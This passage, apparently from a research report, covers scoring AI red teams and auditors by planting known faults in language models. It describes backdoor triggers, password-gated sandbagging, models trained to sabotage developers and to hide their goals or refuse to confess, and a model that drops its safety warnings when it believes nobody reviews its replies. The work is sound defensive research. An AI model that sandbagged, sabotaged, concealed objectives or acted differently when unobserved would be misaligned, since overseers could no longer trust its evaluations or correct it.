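For language models, neuron coverage may be more useful for spotting unusual inputs. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreaks and ordinary queries produce significantly different coverage, and proposed using the difference to detect jailbreaks and decide which tests to run first. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models* (2026) found that adversarial inputs add significantly more coverage than harmless ones. A red team could use these differences to pick promising attacks, but neither finding means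 that a team with high coverage has found most of a model's failures.

Other researchers tried mutation, which means planting faults deliberately. *DeepMutation* (2018) planted them in the training data, in the training program or directly in the finished network, and tested the idea on three image-recognition models. A later tool, DeepCrime, based its mutations on real mistakes by developers. *DeepMetis* (2021) reports that DeepCrime implements 24 of the 35 kinds of mutation proposed for it. Some of these faults can be made larger or smaller, for example by changing the share of training examples with a wrong label, so DeepCrime tries different values to see which ones the tests detect.

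Faults planted to test a red team should probably imitate failures that have happened. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) cites evidence that mutants made by altering a finished network, without reference to real faults, are less sensitive to the quality of a test set, so a weak test set and a strong one could get similar scores.

### From a list of defects to a score

The procedure begins with a fault model, here a list of defects the email assistant could plausibly have. The assistant might obey forged tags, accept any claim of a manager's authority, or treat text in a calendar invitation as an instruction. The owner can take many of these defects from past incidents.

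For each fault, the owner makes a copy of the model with the fault planted and a matched control. The control gets the same amount of extra training on similar mail, but without the fault. If the control had no extra training, the red team might learn to recognise extra training instead of the fault.

The owner then checks that the known trigger produces the defect more often in the faulty copy than in the control. If the faulty copy leaks a message on 30 of 100 attempts and the control leaks on one, the pair is usable. If both leak once, the faulty copy is in practice an equivalent mutant, and the owner should rework it or leave it out.

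Someone outside the red team shuffles the copies and hides which are which. The team doesn't know how many are faulty. It spends the same time on each copy and follows a rule, set beforehand, for when to flag one. The rule might require a leak that recurs in at least three of ten repeats. Two rates then describe the team:

mutation score = planted-fault models flagged / planted-fault models whose defect shows

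false-alarm rate = controls flagged / all controls

The mutation score estimates how often the team's procedure flags an unsafe model, and the false-alarm rate estimates how often it flags an acceptable one. Both elicitation rates are needed to calculate how much evidence a clean result provides that a model is acceptable.

### Where to plant the fault

The owner can plant a fault in the model, in its safety training, or in the software around it.

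| Method | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a behaviour | Train a copy on conversations in which it obeys forged tags | Can create a hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger | The extra training may leave traces |
| Remove part of the safety training | Train a copy without the examples of resisting forged tags | Probably the closest to a natural gap | Requires control of the training, and the copy may resist forged tags anyway |
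| Alter the system prompt | Add a secret exception to the rule against forwarding | Takes minutes | The model may reveal the exception or ignore it |
| Alter a filter | Stop scanning attachments | Easy to check and undo | Tests the product more than the model |

Most published experiments plant faults by fine-tuning the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. According to Boyer's (2025) presentation on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic set ten behaviours through the system prompt in its 2025 tests of automated auditors, which takes less work than fine-tuning.

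Planting a fault by removing part of the safety training deserves more attention than it has had. Natural weaknesses often exist because training never covered some kind of attack, and removing training creates the same kind of gap, whereas fine-tuning adds a new behaviour. A developer who already trains several versions of a model could leave one class of attack out of the safety training for one version at little extra cost.

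A red team may do well on faults from one source and badly on faults from another, so a single score can hide a weakness. For example, a red team that caught nine of ten altered prompts for the email assistant but only three of ten fine-tuned copies would score 60% overall. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, reports separate mutation scores for changes to the prompt, the tools, the model and the context.

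### Blind tests with human auditors

The best-known experiment of this kind is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. The game showed that auditors can uncover a concealed fault, but it used only one model with a planted fault and no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms.

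In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added benign models. One team fine-tuned two models to sandbag, or conceal their abilities in a test, by doing badly unless the prompt contained a password. It also fine-tuned three benign models to have odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, to prove that the fault was real. Training was not allowed to lower the benign models' scores by more than five points.

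The auditors had 160 person-hours for the five models. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but not train the models. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models, so they classified only one model correctly, and a flag was no evidence that a model was faulty. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

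Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the three saboteurs and two benign models. He got all five right. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed which ones they were would get all five right one time in ten.

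Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three models. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always described it in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when the program averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. Scoring each stage separately shows the developer that the attacks worked and the reporting needs repair, which a single score for the whole process would have hidden.

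The experiment also shows why control models have to be similar to the models being tested. The benign models had received some of the same extra training as the saboteurs, and both groups misbehaved more than Anthropic's production model. With the production model as the control, average scores alone would have exposed every saboteur, and the automated auditor would have appeared to work unaided.

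### Benchmarks of planted behaviours

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic avoided this problem by using AI agents, which can start afresh each time. One agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a program pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Another agent, which probes a model for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review its transcripts. A third builds tests for a behaviour a researcher names, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

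AuditBench allows such tests on a larger scale, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B that cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of the two ways of planting it and two kinds of training against confessing it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without the training against confessing, document-trained models confessed on more than half of a set of test prompts. The stronger kind of training reduced this to under 2%.

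An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a tool that writes many varied openings and lets the model continue them as plain text, outside the chat format. It raised the rate to 58.0%.

The way the researchers planted the fault mattered about as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On the harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A mutation score therefore means little unless researchers also report how they planted the faults.

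Different methods also found different faults. One of the tools gave the agent transcripts from Petri, a program that had tested each model with 106 prepared scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With the transcripts, the agent recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. The transcripts led the agent to focus on the prepared scenarios and do less probing of its own. A red team that works from a taxonomy could also miss faults if it stops once it has tried everything on the list.

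Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the agent always submits ten guesses. The success rates are therefore mutation scores (the share of planted faults found) without false-alarm rates, and they can't show how far we could trust the agent if it reported no fault.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five pairs of models, each with a faulty model and a matched control. In one pair, both models warned users about obvious dangers, but the faulty one stopped doing so when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks on all ten models, a hundred times each. The attacks exposed the bad behaviour about as often in the controls as in the faulty models, so they did not help distinguish the two. None of the attacks was designed to suggest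 that nobody was watching. A red team that thought to try this might have found all five faults quickly.

Kane and colleagues told the models in each pair apart by fine-tuning both on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of their parameters change. A model that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it more readily than its control. This worked for all five pairs when 5% of the parameters could change. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a guess at the behaviour and permission to train the model. The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

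### Crowds, taxonomies and search on the same faults

No published experiment has tested a crowd, a taxonomy-guided team and an automated search on the same planted faults. AuditBench comes closest, but it compares different tools used by a single agent.

The closest thing to a crowd test is a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. The firm planted hidden triggers in three large language models and a smaller warm-up model, and invited the public to find them. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved one of the large models, according to the organisers' update in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Nobody fully solved the other two. The crowd therefore found two of the four faults, although a typical contestant probably found none. Some contestants did more than prompt the models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*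 describes an attempt that made progress only after the contestant examined the models' internals. The contest had no clean models, and contestants knew that every model had a trigger.

A fair comparison would give each approach the same forty copies of the email assistant, the same access and the same budget. Each member of the crowd would see only a few copies and could not share notes, so that one person's discovery would not spread to everyone. The faults should not all come from the taxonomy that guides one of the teams, because that team would then have an advantage, as AutoPI did when Damianakis and Psounis scored it on PIAtlas. Some faults could come from incident reports and others from people who have never seen the taxonomy.

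One human team would need 1,280 person-hours to audit forty copies if it had 32 person-hours per model, as the sandbagging auditors did in their first phase. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor spent an average of 24 minutes per model, which would come to 16 hours for forty copies, but an automated auditor had already done most of the auditing and the faults were overt.

### Scoring two red teams

Suppose two red-teaming processes each test 20 copies of the email assistant with planted faults and 20 controls. Process A flags 16 of the faulty copies and 2 of the controls, while Process B flags 18 of the faulty copies and 14 of the controls. The last two rows of the table assume that, before testing, a new model is as likely to be faulty as sound.

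| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 70% |
| Evidence from a clean result | 2.17 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Chance of a fault after a clean result | 18% | 25% |
| Chance of a fault after a flag | 89% | 56% |

B has the higher mutation score, but a clean result from A is stronger evidence that a model has no fault. A finds nothing in 20% of faulty copies and 90% of controls, so a clean result divides the odds of a fault by 4.5. B finds nothing in 10% of faulty copies and 30% of controls, so its clean result divides the odds by only 3. B's flags are even weaker evidence because it also flags most sound models. It cleared only 6 of the 20 controls, so an owner would rarely get a clean result from it.

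These figures are uncertain because the experiment used only forty models. The 95% confidence intervals for the mutation scores are 56% to 94% for A and 68% to 99% for B, so either process could be the better detector. The false-alarm rates differ much more clearly, with intervals of 1% to 32% for A and 46% to 88% for B. The experiment is too small to show which process's clean result is stronger evidence. If B had flagged 19 faulty copies instead of 18, its clean result would have carried 2.58 bits, more than A's. If A had flagged 14 instead of 16, the two clean results would have carried the same number of bits.

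A process can also have few false alarms because it hardly ever detects anything. *CleanScore* (2026), for example, planted advantages of known size in data to evaluate audits that check whether a model does better on the public version of a test than it should. With 100 questions, one version of the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less and caught a twenty-point advantage only 4% of the time.

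Planting faults of different sizes would produce a similar curve for a red team. The owner could make copies of the email assistant that obey forged tags half, a tenth or a hundredth of the time. If the team catches nearly all of the first group and none of the last, a clean result is evidence against common failures but not rare ones.

Kaur wants developers to publish such numbers with every clean result and to identify the known-faulty model they used to measure their detection rate. A customer could then see whether a company had tested its red team only on models that did not conceal their sabotage.

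### Estimating the natural faults that remain

Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural ones a team has missed, a method that software engineers call fault seeding. Suppose the owner plants 20 faults in one copy of the email assistant, and a red team finds 16 of them along with 24 natural faults. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found 80% of both:

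estimated natural faults = 24 × 20 / 16 = 30

About six natural faults would remain. This method is capture-recapture with planted faults in place of marked animals, so the team needs one search instead of two.

All 20 planted faults have to be in the same copy of the model. If the owner spread them over 20 copies, the team would have one chance to find each planted fault but 20 chances to find each natural one, because the natural faults are in every copy. The team might then find nearly all the natural faults, and the owner would still estimate that it had missed a fifth of them. Putting 20 faults in one copy is easiest with filters and system prompts. Twenty fine-tuned behaviours could interfere with one another, so the owner would have to check each of them again after adding them all.

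The estimate is rough even if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. The 95% interval for the detection rate, 56% to 94%, gives a total of between 25 and 43 natural faults. That assumption matters more than the uncertainty in the detection rate. If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the team has found 40% of them, and the true total is 60.

### How planted faults can mislead

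Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, so an auditor may notice the traces of training without finding a weakness. Fine-tuning the control models on some harmless habit removes this clue, and training the faulty models to conceal their behaviour makes the test harder. Taylor and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident.

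Planted faults may also be stranger than natural ones. The trigger for Jane Street's warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, and finding it tests a contestant's talent for puzzles more than skill at finding ordinary weaknesses. The owner of the email assistant can check for this problem by having a red team test an older version whose natural faults are already known. If a team that has never seen that version finds about the same share of its natural faults as of the planted ones, the planted faults are a reasonable substitute.

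Researchers can also test a method on natural behaviours that others have already documented. Kane and colleagues tested theirs on Qwen3.6‑35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained only 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of the fabrication score it got from unrestricted training, and 0% of the equivalent scores for the other two behaviours. This is better evidence for the method than planted faults alone, although it covers only a few behaviours.

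Some planted faults have no visible effect. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench, and only seven showed the planted behaviour clearly enough to pass. Keeping the other six would have lowered every method's score for missing behaviour that was barely present. Before the red team starts, the person who planted the fault should use the known trigger to check that the behaviour appears. Inozemtseva and Holmes, who worked with programs, counted every altered copy that went undetected as equivalent to the original. Doing the same with models would give every red team a perfect score, because no missed fault would count against it.

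Other planted faults appear in more situations than intended. Jane Street's warm-up trigger often fired at any mention of pi, and the models trained to harm Anthropic also sabotaged some unrelated coding work. A control can have real faults too, since every copy inherits the original model's natural weaknesses. Counting these as false alarms would penalize the red team for finding them. The owner can rerun each reported attack on the original model and count any failure that also occurs there separately, as a natural fault.

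Finally, teams may learn the set of planted faults. Anthropic used the 2025 game both to develop its investigator agent and to test it, and acknowledges that this may have made the results unrepresentative. AuditBench is public and lists its 14 behaviours. The agent gets ten guesses, so one that had memorised the list could name any ten behaviours and include the right one 71% of the time without sending the model any messages.

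The owner of the email assistant could keep the planted copies private, retire each one after use and make new ones from the same fault model. Changing the proportion of faulty copies would stop the team from working out the answer by counting. The owner could also occasionally add a faulty copy to routine testing without telling the team, to measure how carefully it normally works.
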